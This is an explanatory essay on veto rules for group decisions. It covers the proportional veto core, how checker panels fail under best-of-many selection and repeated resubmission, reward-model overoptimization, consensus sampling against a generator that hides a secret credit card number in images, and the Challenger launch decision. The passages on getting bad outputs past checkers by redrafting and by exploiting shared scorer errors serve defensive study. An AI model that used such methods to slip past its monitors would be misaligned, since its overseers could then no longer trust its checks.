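
With five options, each stakeholder can block one plan alone. The relatives can block the drones, and the patients can block the courier. The relatives and the council can together block the lockers, because both prefer the van, the courier and the nurse to the lockers, and their two vetoes cover the lockers and the drones. The relatives, the council and the shopkeepers all prefer the van and the courier to the nurse, so together they can block the nurse, leaving only the van.

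If the drone supplier goes bankrupt, four plans remain, and no stakeholder can block any of them alone. The relatives and the council can still block the lockers, which they both now rank last, and the relatives, the council and the shopkeepers together can still block the nurse. But the patients have lost their veto over the courier, so the core contains both the van and the courier. They lost it because the drone plan disappeared, although they like the courier no better than before.

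Adding options can also weaken a stakeholder's protection. If someone replaces the single courier plan with ten slightly different versions, the list has 14 plans, and the patients can block only three of them on their own. Whoever writes the list can therefore bring back a blocked option by splitting it into variants, so the stakeholders should agree beforehand on what counts as a separate option.

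The core usually contains more than one option. Ianovski and Kondratev generated 1,000 sets of random rankings for each combination of group size and number of options. With four voters, the core contained on average 35% of the options when there were five and 66% when there were four. To pick a single winner, they recommend veto by consumption, which treats all voters alike, unlike taking turns. Each voter wears away her least-liked remaining option at a constant speed, then moves on to the next when it is gone. In the four-plan example, the lockers are eliminated first, then the nurse, then the courier, so the van wins.

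Finding the core by checking every possible group soon becomes impractical, because 30 voters can form more than a billion groups. Ianovski and Kondratev found a method whose running time grows only polynomially, so a computer can handle large votes. A proportional veto limits the harm to minorities, but it doesn't guarantee that voters rank the options honestly. Ianovski and Kondratev's results also show that a voter who judges the core by its worst option can quickly work out how to gain from a false ranking.

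The proportional veto also conflicts with majority rule. Kondratev and Ianovski (2024), in *Veto Core Consistent Preference Aggregation*, give an example with five voters and six options in which three voters rank the same option first. The other two rank it last, so either of them can block it. The only option left in the core is one that nobody ranks higher than third. Choosing this way may be sensible when drafting a treaty that countries are free to leave, but not when electing a president. Kondratev and Ianovski report that other researchers have used the proportional veto to study where to build a wind farm and how to dispose of spent nuclear fuel.

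Some stakeholders have more to lose than others. *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) therefore allows unequal weights for both voters and options. *k-Approval Veto* (2025) weights each option by how many voters rank it among their top k, so removing a popular option takes more veto power. If k equals the number of options, all the weights are equal and the result is Moulin's core.

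If the first choice may fall through, the hospital needs a full ranking, not just a winner. *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (Micha and Kizilkaya, 2026) extends the proportional veto to this case. Protection is strongest at the top of the ranking and weakens further down. In a list of five, a group has its full blocking power over first place, 60% of it over third and 20% over last. The paper also adds a stronger condition, because a group might keep each plan it dislikes from ranking too high and still see several of them near the top together. An algorithm can construct such a ranking in polynomial time, but no fast method is known for checking whether an existing ranking meets the stronger condition.

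### Disliking an option and refusing it

Moulin's rule uses only rankings, which don't show whether a voter finds her last choice unacceptable or just likes it less than the others. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which almost everyone approves almost every option, yet the only option left in the core is one that nobody approves. The paper studies how to form a permitted set from people's attitudes, so it asks each voter for a ranking and a list of the options she accepts.

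In their "disapproval veto core", voters can help block an option only if they find it unacceptable, so the relatives and the council could no longer block the lockers just because they preferred the van. But this rule can permit very unpopular options if the objectors disagree about what would be better. Dong and colleagues tested it on 319 sets of four AI-written answers to ethical questions, which people had ranked and could flag as unacceptable. In 52 sets, the rule permitted an answer that fewer than half of the voters approved.

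Requiring majority approval has the opposite weakness. In 50 of the 319 sets, it permitted an answer that a minority could have blocked with its proportional share of vetoes. The same happened in 37 of 60 tests based on a survey about who should receive donated kidneys.

Dong and colleagues prefer a version that compares the number of objectors with the number of people who approve the option, instead of with the number of all voters. If everyone outside a group of s of the n voters approves, the group's power rises from s/n to s/(n − s).

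| Objectors, out of 100 voters | Share of options they can block: disapproval veto core | Share they can block: approval-weighted version |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 11% |
| 25 | 25% | 33% |
| 40 | 40% | 67% |
| 50 | 50% | 100% |

Small groups gain little, but an option that most voters reject can never pass. In the tests, every option this version permitted had majority approval, and no minority could have blocked any of them with its proportional share.

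It would also restore the patients' veto over the courier when only four plans remain. They rank the courier last, and even if the other three stakeholders approve it, the ratio of one objector to three approvers gives the patients a blocking power of 1/3, more than the 1/4 needed to block a last choice out of four. But if the patients found both the courier and the van unacceptable and the others approved both, they could block only the courier. A patient's refusal to share her address can't depend on such a quota. It should remove options before the voting starts, and the stakeholders can then use their limited vetoes to settle which of the remaining plans they will accept.

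## Does choosing the best of many options weaken the checks?

The error rates so far describe a panel that judges one option at a time. If the hospital looks through many plans and buys the most useful one the panel allows, its chance of buying a bad plan can be far higher than the panel's miss rate.

### Attractive violations

Suppose the hospital has 2,000 plans and 20 of them are unsafe. Unsafe plans often score well because leaving out precautions saves money and time, so suppose these 20 have the highest utility scores. The hospital will then buy an unsafe plan if the panel wrongly allows even one of them.

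If the panel misses a share q of violations and its errors on different plans are independent, the chance that at least one of m unsafe plans gets through is 1 − (1 − q)^m. The table applies this to the five-checker panel.

| Rule | One unsafe plan gets through | At least one of 20 gets through | Unsafe plans that make this more likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single checker | 20% | 99% | 4 |
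| Majority | 5.8% | 70% | 12 |
| Two objections block | 0.67% | 13% | 103 |
| Any-veto rule | 0.03% | 0.6% | 2,166 |

When it takes two objections to block a plan, a hospital that picks at random from the permitted plans gets an unsafe one about once in 14,000 times, while one that picks the highest-scoring plan gets an unsafe one 13% of the time. The panel is equally accurate in both cases, but ranking by utility puts any unsafe plan the panel missed at the top of the list. If unsafe plans scored no better than safe ones, ranking would not add to the risk.

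Checkers who share errors make the problem much worse. For the panel that copies one verdict on 30% of options, the figure under the any-veto rule rises from 0.6% to 71%.

Strict rules also do less harm when there are many options. When the panel wrongly blocks a good plan, the hospital loses only the difference in value between that plan and the next acceptable one. The any-veto rule blocks 22.6% of acceptable plans, but if the list contains many good plans of similar value, the hospital loses almost nothing by moving down a place or two.

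### Redrafting until something passes

Someone with a single bad plan can change a few words and submit it again. If every draft gets a fresh verdict, 20 drafts are as likely to succeed as 20 different bad plans. A bad plan would need about 17 submissions on average to pass a majority vote, 149 if two objections block it, and 3,125 under the any-veto rule.

Similar drafts tend to get similar verdicts, however. If the panel always repeated its first verdict, redrafting would leave the chance of passing a majority vote at 5.8%. If it repeated its previous verdict 90% of the time and judged afresh otherwise, the chance that at least one of 20 drafts passed would be 16%. But shared errors can help the person submitting the plan, because wording that gets one bad plan past the panel will probably work for others too.

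*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) studied language models that keep writing programs until one passes a set of tests. When a model was allowed more attempts, a larger share of the programs that passed were wrong, even though each new attempt at a task is no more likely to be wrong than the last. This happens because the models solve easy tasks within a few attempts. Later passes come mostly from hard tasks, where passing programs are more often wrong.

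A formula in *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows why hard tasks are a problem. If a model is right with probability α, and the checker passes every right answer and a share ε of wrong ones, the share of passing answers that are wrong is

(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε).

If ε is 5%, this is about 5% for a model that is right half the time, but 49% for a model that is right 5% of the time.

### Checking before or after ranking

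The hospital can check every plan and then rank those that pass, or it can rank all the plans first and check them from the top down until the panel approves one. If each plan has one fixed verdict, both methods choose the highest-scoring plan that the panel allows. Ranking first saves work. If all 2,000 plans were acceptable, the hospital would check only about 1.3 of them on average under the any-veto rule. But ranking first offers no extra protection, because the panel still starts with the unsafe plans at the top of the ranking.

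The methods can give different results if verdicts vary from one check to the next and the hospital allows rechecks. Staff who already know which plan scores highest may ask for another check instead of moving on. If the hospital checks each blocked plan up to three times, the 20 unsafe plans get up to 60 chances to pass. The probability that at least one passes rises from 70% to 97% under majority rule, and from 0.6% to 1.9% under the any-veto rule.

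Rechecking approvals strengthens the checks. If a plan must pass two independent majority votes instead of one, the chance that at least one of the 20 unsafe plans gets through falls from 70% to 6.5%.

But second opinions are often not independent. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) analysed the verdicts of eight language-model judges on answers to mathematics problems. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. Taking the majority of nine calls to randomly chosen judges, instead of making one call, increased the acceptance of wrong answers by 5% and of right answers by only 3%. On a set of hard science questions, the same change reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by 25% and increased the acceptance of right answers by 7%. Iyengar proves that when a system can draw unlimited answers to a question, extra calls make accepted answers more reliable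 only if they multiply the acceptance rate of right answers by a larger factor than that of wrong answers.

### Searching harder with one scorer

The damage from a longer search depends on how the system chooses among the options that pass. Iyengar gives an exact formula for a system that draws N answers to a question and picks at random among those its checker accepts. If a is the chance that an answer is both right and accepted, and b is the chance that it is accepted, the system succeeds with probability

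(a/b) × (1 − (1 − b)^N).

Suppose a model is right 20% of the time, and the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Then the chance that an answer is both right and accepted (a) is 18%, and the chance that it is accepted at all (b) is 26%. The chance of success rises from 18% with one answer to 66% with ten, but it can never exceed 69%, because only 69% of accepted answers are right, however many the model draws.

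Picking the highest-scoring answer can make results worse as the number of answers to choose from grows. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small language model write up to 512 answers to each question. A reward model, trained to score answers by their quality, then chose the one it scored highest.

| Questions | Best accuracy at any number of answers | Accuracy with 512 answers | With a penalty for unusual answers, 512 | Penalty alone, 512 |
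|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

Yu and colleagues attribute the decline to unusual answers, on which the reward model's scores are unreliable. To detect such answers, they trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. It predicts poorly when an answer is unusual, so they subtracted its prediction error from the score. This reduced the decline on all three sets. On the two harder sets, however, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked even better, so by then the reward model's scores were making the choices worse.

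### Taking the average or the lowest score

A bad answer should be less likely to get high scores from several scorers than from one. Two 2023 studies tested this with sets of five reward models and reached different conclusions about how to combine the scores.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues chose the best of up to 12,500 answers and measured quality with a larger reward model. When a quarter of the scorers' training labels were wrong, choosing by the average score eventually made the answers worse as the number of answers to choose from grew, but choosing by the lowest score did not.

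Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained their scorers mostly on human preferences. They found that averaging the scores usually worked as well as any other method, or nearly as well, while using the lowest score was generally worse. They chose among at most 64 answers, which may explain part of the disagreement, since choosing among fewer answers exposes fewer of the scorers' mistakes.

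Neither method helps if every scorer rewards the same flaw. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to score well with all five reward models, about half of its answers were lists, compared with about 8% of those in the human preference data.

More recent work has clarified when each method makes sense. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the average and the lowest score are the two extremes of one formula:

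combined score = −t × ln(average of e^(−score/t)).

The number t sets how cautious the formula is. The drones' earlier scores of 0.95 for privacy, 0.90 for budget and 0.10 for safety illustrate this.

| t | Combined score |
|---|---|
| very large | 0.65 (the average) |
| 1 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 |
| close to zero | 0.10 (the lowest score) |

According to Hahami and colleagues, taking the lowest score is appropriate when the scorers could be arbitrarily wrong, and the average is enough when the system stays close to its original behaviour. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses the lowest of several reward estimates, which is the most cautious choice.

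Ranking plans by their lowest score is still not a veto. If every plan's lowest score is under 0.3, the hospital will buy the highest-ranked one unless it also sets a minimum score.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how far the average can overrate the winner. Suppose J scorers have errors with the same standard deviation σ and an average correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is

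v = σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

If large errors are rare enough, as with a normal distribution, the expected overstatement for the best of K answers is at most √(2v × ln K), not counting any bias that affects all answers equally. This limit grows slowly with K and is only 73% higher for 1,000 answers than for 10. With 1,000 answers and a correlation of 0.3, it is 3.7σ for one scorer, 2.5σ for five and 2.0σ for an unlimited number. Errors that the scorers share remain however many scorers are added, and comparing the scores can't reveal them, as with yes-or-no verdicts.

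Afrin and Shihab also compared the methods using five scorers and 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics questions. Ranking answers by their lowest score selected a right answer on 10.8% of questions, and ranking them by their average score did so on 10.0%, a difference too small to show which method is better. The model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so this test gives little evidence about systems that are usually right.

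### Consensus sampling

Some harmful outputs pass every inspection, such as a picture containing a secret message that no examiner could detect. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) therefore proposes an algorithm that compares how likely k generators are to produce an output, instead of judging the output itself. The algorithm assumes that at least s of the k generators are safe.

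1. Pick a generator at random and have it produce an output.
2. Calculate the probability with which each of the k generators would produce that output.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these figures divided by the average of all k.
4. If the output fails, start again, and after R failed rounds return nothing.

Suppose there are three generators and s is 2. If their probabilities of producing a plan are 10%, 8% and 6%, the algorithm accepts the plan 87.5% of the time. If one generator would produce a harmful plan 30% of the time and the other two only 0.1% of the time each, the algorithm accepts it about 1% of the time.

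The algorithm is certain to reject an output only if at least s generators would never produce it. Setting s to 1 gives every generator a veto, so a single hostile generator can block every output. The algorithm accepts any output when s equals k.

The algorithm's chance of returning a harmful output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest generators, where R is the number of rounds, because each round is another chance to return something harmful. This holds for any definition of harm, and nobody has to know which generators are safe. For example, if the two safest generators each produce something harmful once in a million times, the algorithm with ten rounds returns something harmful at most once in 100,000. The guarantee covers one request, so the risk can add up over many requests, and it helps little if the safest generators are themselves dangerous.

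The algorithm abstains when the safe generators rarely produce the same outputs. Their overlap is the lowest probability that any safe generator gives an output, summed over all outputs. With three generators, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, the algorithm abstains at most 35% of the time after ten rounds and at most 4% after thirty. Different language models may overlap very little on long texts, so the method is better suited to short or tightly specified answers.

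Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image requests, using three sources, one of which hid a made-up credit card number in its pictures. Picking a source at random would return one of these pictures a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one. It abstained on 37% of requests when it had one round and on none when it had four. With so few requests, the true failure rate could still be as high as 12%, and the hostile source was deliberately simple.

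*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) includes a version that abstains less often. If every round fails, it tosses a coin and either abstains or returns one of the candidates it has already rejected. This weakens the veto because the last step requires no minimum level of agreement.

### Matching the checks to the search

The hospital can make each verdict binding so that people can't keep requesting checks until they get a favourable verdict. A plan should get another check only if the plan or the evidence has changed. When someone makes a small change, the old objection should stand until the checker agrees that the change resolves it. If the hospital rechecks an unchanged plan, it should add the new verdicts to the old ones rather than replace them.

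Limiting resubmissions can keep most of the benefit of second chances. The table assumes every draft gets a fresh verdict from the five-checker panel under the any-veto rule.

| Submissions allowed | A bad plan gets through | An acceptable plan never gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 22.6% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 1.2% |
| 20 | 0.64% | almost never |

Three submissions give lower rates of both errors than a single submission with a threshold of two objections, though they can take up to 15 verdicts instead of five.

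The threshold should also depend on the number of options. Iyengar found this on software repair tasks, where a language model scored each proposed repair. With one attempt, requiring a score of at least 0.5 cut the share of solved tasks from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct repairs and there were no other attempts to choose from. The best plan used no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter filter for four or more.

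If the hospital expects up to 20 attractive violations and wants at most a 1% chance that any of them gets through, the panel may miss only about 0.05% of violations. Five independent checkers meet this limit under the any-veto rule. Ten independent checkers who block on at least three objections also meet it, and they wrongly block 1.2% of acceptable plans, compared with 22.6% for the five. For the five-checker panel that copies on 30% of options, no threshold brings the miss rate below 6%, so even one attractive violation would put it over the 1% limit. The hospital would then need checkers with separate evidence.

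## What should happen when every option is vetoed, or a veto looks mistaken?

The hospital's three checkers forbid three of its five plans, leaving the weekly van and the lockers. Suppose the hospital adds two more checkers. One checks storage and forbids the lockers because they have no refrigeration. The other checks timing and forbids the van because some medicines keep for only three days, which leaves the permitted set empty.

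Under the any-veto rule, a new checker can remove options but never add any. If each of m checkers independently allows a fraction a of plans, a plan passes all of them with probability a^m, and none of N plans passes with probability (1 − a^m)^N. The table assumes that each checker allows 70% of plans.

| Checkers | Plans that pass, out of five | None of 5 plans passes | None of 50 plans passes |
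|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 0.2% | almost never |
| 3 | 1.7 | 12% | almost never |
| 5 | 0.8 | 40% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 87% | 24% |

Real objections are rarely independent. More plans survive than the table shows if the objections fall on the same few bad plans, and fewer survive if the constraints conflict, as frequent deliveries and a small budget do.

The set can also be empty by mistake. If two acceptable plans remain, the five-checker panel will wrongly block both about 5% of the time under the any-veto rule. Before giving anything up, the hospital should find out whether its constraints really conflict or a checker has made an error.

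### Ways out of an empty set

If the conflict is real, the quickest response is to use a fallback that everyone agreed on in advance, such as letting relatives keep collecting the medicines. Without one, supporters of the drones can argue that there is no alternative.

The fallback gives the hospital time to look for new plans, and each objection points to something to change. For example, the courier firm could agree to delete the patient list after every round. The hospital should then show the whole revised plan to every checker, since the firm may charge more for it.

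Planning further ahead can keep a system from reaching a point where every option is vetoed. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an automated car overtaking a long truck on a road with a no-overtaking sign ahead. If the car plans only a short distance ahead, it obeys every rule until it has no room to finish overtaking or return to its lane, and then it can't avoid breaking one. A car that reacts as soon as its sensors detect the sign can return to its lane in time.

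The hospital can also take the conflict to a named person, but that person needs authority over the constraint in question. A director may be able to raise the budget, but she can't consent on a patient's behalf or make an unsafe drone safe by approving it.

### Breaking the least important rule first

The remaining response is to relax constraints in an order of priority declared beforehand. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this for self-driving cars. A rulebook is a set of rules ranked by priority, though some pairs of rules may be left unranked. Every possible outcome has a score for how badly it breaks each rule, with zero meaning full compliance. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y does, there is a higher-priority rule that x breaks less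 badly.

Rulebooks have "no concept of infeasibility", because a car about to crash still has to do something. In one of Censi and colleagues' examples, a car with an obstacle in its lane has four possible paths.

| Path | Stays blocked? | Leaves its lane? | Passes too close? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: stay behind the obstacle | yes | no | yes |
| b: squeeze past within the lane | no | no | yes |
| c: go round outside the lane | no | yes | no |
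| d: take a longer way round outside the lane | no | yes | no |

Every path breaks a rule, so a filter would return nothing. The rulebook puts "don't stay blocked" at the top and "take a short path" at the bottom. The car takes path b if keeping to the lane ranks above keeping a safe distance, and path c if the order is reversed. If the rulebook leaves the two unranked, b and c are not comparable and the developers may choose either.

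This method needs to measure how badly each option breaks a rule, not just whether it does. If a rule gives the same penalty for any speed above 45 km/h, a car that has to break the limit gains nothing by breaking it only briefly. Censi and colleagues therefore measure how long the car stays above the limit and, for collisions, how much energy it transfers to human bodies. A hospital that might relax its budget would likewise need to know how far each plan exceeds it.

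A rulebook preserves vetoes as long as every goal ranks below every constraint. An option that meets all the constraints then beats any option that breaks one, as it would under a filter. But *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) notes that a "rule" can also be a performance criterion, such as comfort or efficiency. A hospital that ranked utility above privacy would choose the courier over an acceptable van. Giving rules equal rank can also weaken a veto. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) equates equal importance with the weighted approach, in which doing well on one rule can make up for breaking another.

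A drawback of strict priority is that the smallest breach of a higher rule outweighs any breach of a lower one. If privacy ranks above budget, the hospital must spend any sum it can find to stop a driver from seeing one address. Limiting how far each rule can be breached would prevent this, but could again leave no permitted option.

The priority order should be public before anyone sees the options, or supporters of the drones could put safety last. Censi and colleagues argue that nations, not engineers, should settle the priorities for safety and liability after public debate. They estimate that a complete set of driving rules for Massachusetts or Singapore would have about 200 rules in about a dozen priority groups. *ScenicRules* (2026) lets users reorder whole groups instead of single rules, for situations such as encountering an emergency vehicle.

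Censi and colleagues show that a new rule is guaranteed to preserve existing comparisons only if it is added at the bottom of the ranking. When the hospital discovers a serious new danger, it has to put a rule about it near the top, so it also has to reconsider its earlier choices.

Human drivers who break a rule to prevent greater harm can invoke the legal defence of necessity. According to *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), some researchers have tried to encode this defence so that an automated car can choose a lesser violation when no fully lawful action exists. The hospital should likewise relax a constraint only when it has found no plan that meets all of them.

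### Doing nothing can break a rule

In the obstacle example, a car that ranks lane keeping above distance moves only because a rule forbids staying blocked. Without that rule, paths a and b would tie on lane keeping and distance, so the car would choose path a, the shortest of the four, and stay behind the obstacle permanently.

The hospital's fallback could be chosen in the same way. If relatives keep collecting the medicines, the privacy, budget and safety checkers all approve, because nobody passes on a patient list, the hospital spends nothing and no drone flies. But a patient with no relatives nearby gets no medicine. If the hospital has a duty to supply every patient, doing nothing breaches that duty, and the hospital needs a checker that can detect the breach. Otherwise the status quo gains an advantage beyond the one vetoes already give it.

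Once the fallback has its own verdict, the hospital can compare it with the other plans. Each of the five plans breaks one constraint, and sending the nurse would exceed the budget. If the hospital has ranked the budget below its other constraints, including the duty to supply every patient, it should send the nurse. This works only if the money exists and someone can raise the budget.

### Reviewing an objection or counting votes again

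The budget objection is correct, because the nurse does cost too much. Suppose instead that one of five engineers vetoes the drones because he believes the battery overheats, and the hospital suspects that he is wrong. The hospital could hold a recount by asking whether the other four agree, but that would replace the any-veto rule with a higher objection threshold after the votes are in. It could instead review the objection by testing whether the battery overheats.

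Letting a reviewer lift vetoes can reduce false blocks, but the reviewer's mistakes let violations through. Suppose a reviewer examines every veto from the five-checker panel under the any-veto rule, lifts 90% of the false blocks and wrongly lifts 10% of the correct ones. False blocks fall from 22.6% to about 2.3%, but missed violations rise from 0.03% to about 10%. Because the panel sends almost every violation to the reviewer, the whole system misses about as many as the reviewer does.

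Requiring two objections gives the same rate of false blocks and misses only 0.67% of violations. To do as well, the reviewer would have to wrongly lift fewer than about 0.64% of correct vetoes.

A reviewer is more useful when there are some cases in which they cannot overrule the checkers. The table assumes that the reviewer is equally accurate however many checkers objected, and that the reviewer's errors are independent of the checkers' errors. It gives the total errors over 10,000 plans, 1% of which are violations, counting each missed violation as 100 false blocks.

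| Rule | Missed violations | False blocks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One objection blocks, no review | 0.03% | 22.6% | 2,243 |
| One objection blocks, reviewer can lift any veto | 10.0% | 2.3% | 1,227 |
| Reviewer decides on one objection, two or more block | 0.10% | 4.3% | 435 |
| Two objections block, no review | 0.67% | 2.3% | 291 |
| One objection passes, reviewer decides on two, three or more block | 1.2% | 0.33% | 151 |

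The last rule results in the smallest loss because it uses the reviewer where the votes leave the most doubt. If a missed violation is more than about 360 times as bad as a false block, the reviewer should examine lone objections instead. In either case, one reviewer should not be able to overrule three or more independent objectors. These rules suit panels whose members test the same constraint. But when a patient refuses to share her address, a reviewer can only check whether the plan would use it.

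### The decision to launch Challenger

Before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, managers overruled an objection without an independent review. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the Challenger accident, reconstructed the decision from the testimony of those involved.

Morton Thiokol made the motors for the shuttle's booster rockets, which used rubber O-rings to keep hot gas from escaping through the motor joints. On 27 January, the day before the launch, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and on that flight gas had blown past the first ring and blackened the grease behind it. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rubber would move into place too slowly to seal the joint. On a conference call that evening, Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, recommended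 against launching below 53°F.

NASA's booster managers disputed the evidence, partly because gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. One of them, George Hardy, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it, which in practice gave Thiokol a veto.

Thiokol's side asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. The engineer Roger Boisjoly recalls on the Online Ethics Center website that the general manager, Jerry Mason, began by saying, "We have to make a management decision." Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson again argued against launching, and Boisjoly testified that no engineer spoke in favour. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers held the final discussion without polling the engineers.

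When the call resumed, Thiokol recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed and took the silence as agreement. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, and all seven people on board died.

The managers had reasons. O-rings had sealed in tests even with large pieces cut out of them, and each joint had a backup ring. Mason told the Presidential Commission that nobody could calculate how much the cold would slow the first ring, so somebody had to make a judgement. But the engineers feared that the first ring would seat so late that the backup could no longer take over, and the tests on cut rings did not settle that. When asked whether his remark about hats had pressured a subordinate, Mason said he hoped not, but that "it could be interpreted that way".

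The burden of proof had also shifted to those who opposed the launch. Before earlier launches, Thiokol had to show that its motors were ready. That evening, Lund testified, the company tried to prove to NASA that they were not ready, and couldn't. Boisjoly had no measurements to quantify the danger. When objectors carry the burden of proof, missing data count in favour of going ahead, which makes poorly understood dangers easier to dismiss.

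Something similar happened with the ice on the launch pad, when Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, told NASA that it could not assure a safe flight. NASA's managers did not take this as a refusal. The Commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous and concluded that ice did not cause the accident, but it still criticised NASA for appearing to demand proof that the launch was unsafe. A checker who means to forbid an option should have to say so, and whoever runs the vote should ask for a plain verdict.

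The officials who gave the final approval never heard about Thiokol's objection. The launch director testified that he would not have launched if he had known. The manager of the booster project had also restricted launches because of earlier O-ring damage, then waived the restriction six times in a row. The two most senior levels of shuttle management didn't know about the restriction or the waivers.

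A fair poll of Thiokol's engineers would probably have upheld the veto, but the managers polled only themselves. In the Online Ethics Center's *Post-Disaster Treatment*, Boisjoly writes that Mason later spoke to some of the engineers and interpreted their answers as support for the launch. Boisjoly rejects this interpretation because those engineers had said nothing at the time.

### Conditions for lifting a veto

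Boisjoly accepted that managers may hear an engineer's advice and decide against it. His case suggests what they should have to do first.

Anyone who wants a veto lifted has to answer the objection with new evidence or show a mistake in it. A better argument about a different danger isn't enough, and neither is the objector's failure to prove that disaster will follow. If a hospital's engineer says a battery overheats, somebody has to test it at the temperatures he is worried about.

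A named reviewer who gains nothing from approval should make the decision. NASA, for example, delegates power over engineering, safety and health questions to technical authorities. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, their funding is independent of the projects they oversee, and disagreements can rise level by level to the head of the agency. Naming one reviewer also stops planners from asking several until one approves.

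The reviewer should hear the objector before deciding. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) describes a procedure that lets someone with a serious disagreement ask higher management for a timely review without retribution. The procedure gives the objector a right to a review but not a veto. POGO's *Stifling Dissent* reports that some US agencies open such channels to contractors' employees, while others limit them to their own staff. Boisjoly worked for a contractor, so a staff-only channel would not have helped him.

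The reviewer should write down the reason, and the people who accept the risk should read it before they act. The permission should cover one plan and then expire, because a standing permission would amount to a new rule that nobody has approved.

NASA overruled another safety objection before Artemis II, which carried four astronauts around the Moon in 2026. In 2022, an uncrewed spacecraft had returned from a test flight with unexpected damage to its heat shield. Wattles (2026) reports in *Artemis II’s return to Earth will test Orion’s biggest flaw* that the former astronaut Charles Camarda and other experts urged NASA not to fly people with a nearly identical shield. NASA investigated the damage, had an independent team review it and changed the spacecraft's path back to Earth. It also argued that changing how it made the shield would introduce new uncertainties.

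The critics met with NASA's engineers for more than three hours. However, Instapundit's *The New Space Race* quotes a report by Eric Berger that the head of the agency said at the start that he accepted the decision to fly. The meeting may have answered some of the critics' questions, but it came too late to be an open review.

The crew returned safely, and NASA (2026) announced in October that further analysis had confirmed the shield performed as expected. This outcome is weak evidence that NASA was right to overrule the critics, because a shield with a 5% chance of failing would still work 19 times out of 20. Shuttles had landed safely after every O-ring waiver before Challenger, too. NASA's investigation and the new flight path are better reasons to defend the decision than the safe landing.

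### When lifting a veto is too hard

Strict conditions for lifting vetoes also do harm. If 1% of 10,000 plans contain violations, the five-checker panel issues about 2,340 vetoes under the any-veto rule, and only about 100 of them are correct. A three-hour hearing for each veto would take about 7,000 hours in total, while patients waited for their medicines. After the Challenger disaster, someone at a Houston company told the Los Angeles Times (*Warning Signals Were Lost*) that NASA would launch only once every ten years if every fine detail had to reach the top.

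Checkers may also keep quiet about a doubt if raising it stops everything for a month. A full hearing therefore makes sense for dangers that could kill someone, while a quick second look is enough for a lone objection about a late delivery. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* similarly excludes complaints such as those from someone who prefers another method but can live with the chosen one. A dissent must have a sound rationale and matter enough for higher management to review it, and it goes on record only if the dissenter asks.

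About 96% of those vetoes are false blocks, so even a careful reviewer may start lifting them out of habit. If a reviewer keeps lifting the same checker's objections, the hospital should retest the checker and either correct it or stop letting it block plans on its own. After two or three O-ring waivers, NASA should likewise have repaired the joint or shown that the restriction was unnecessary.
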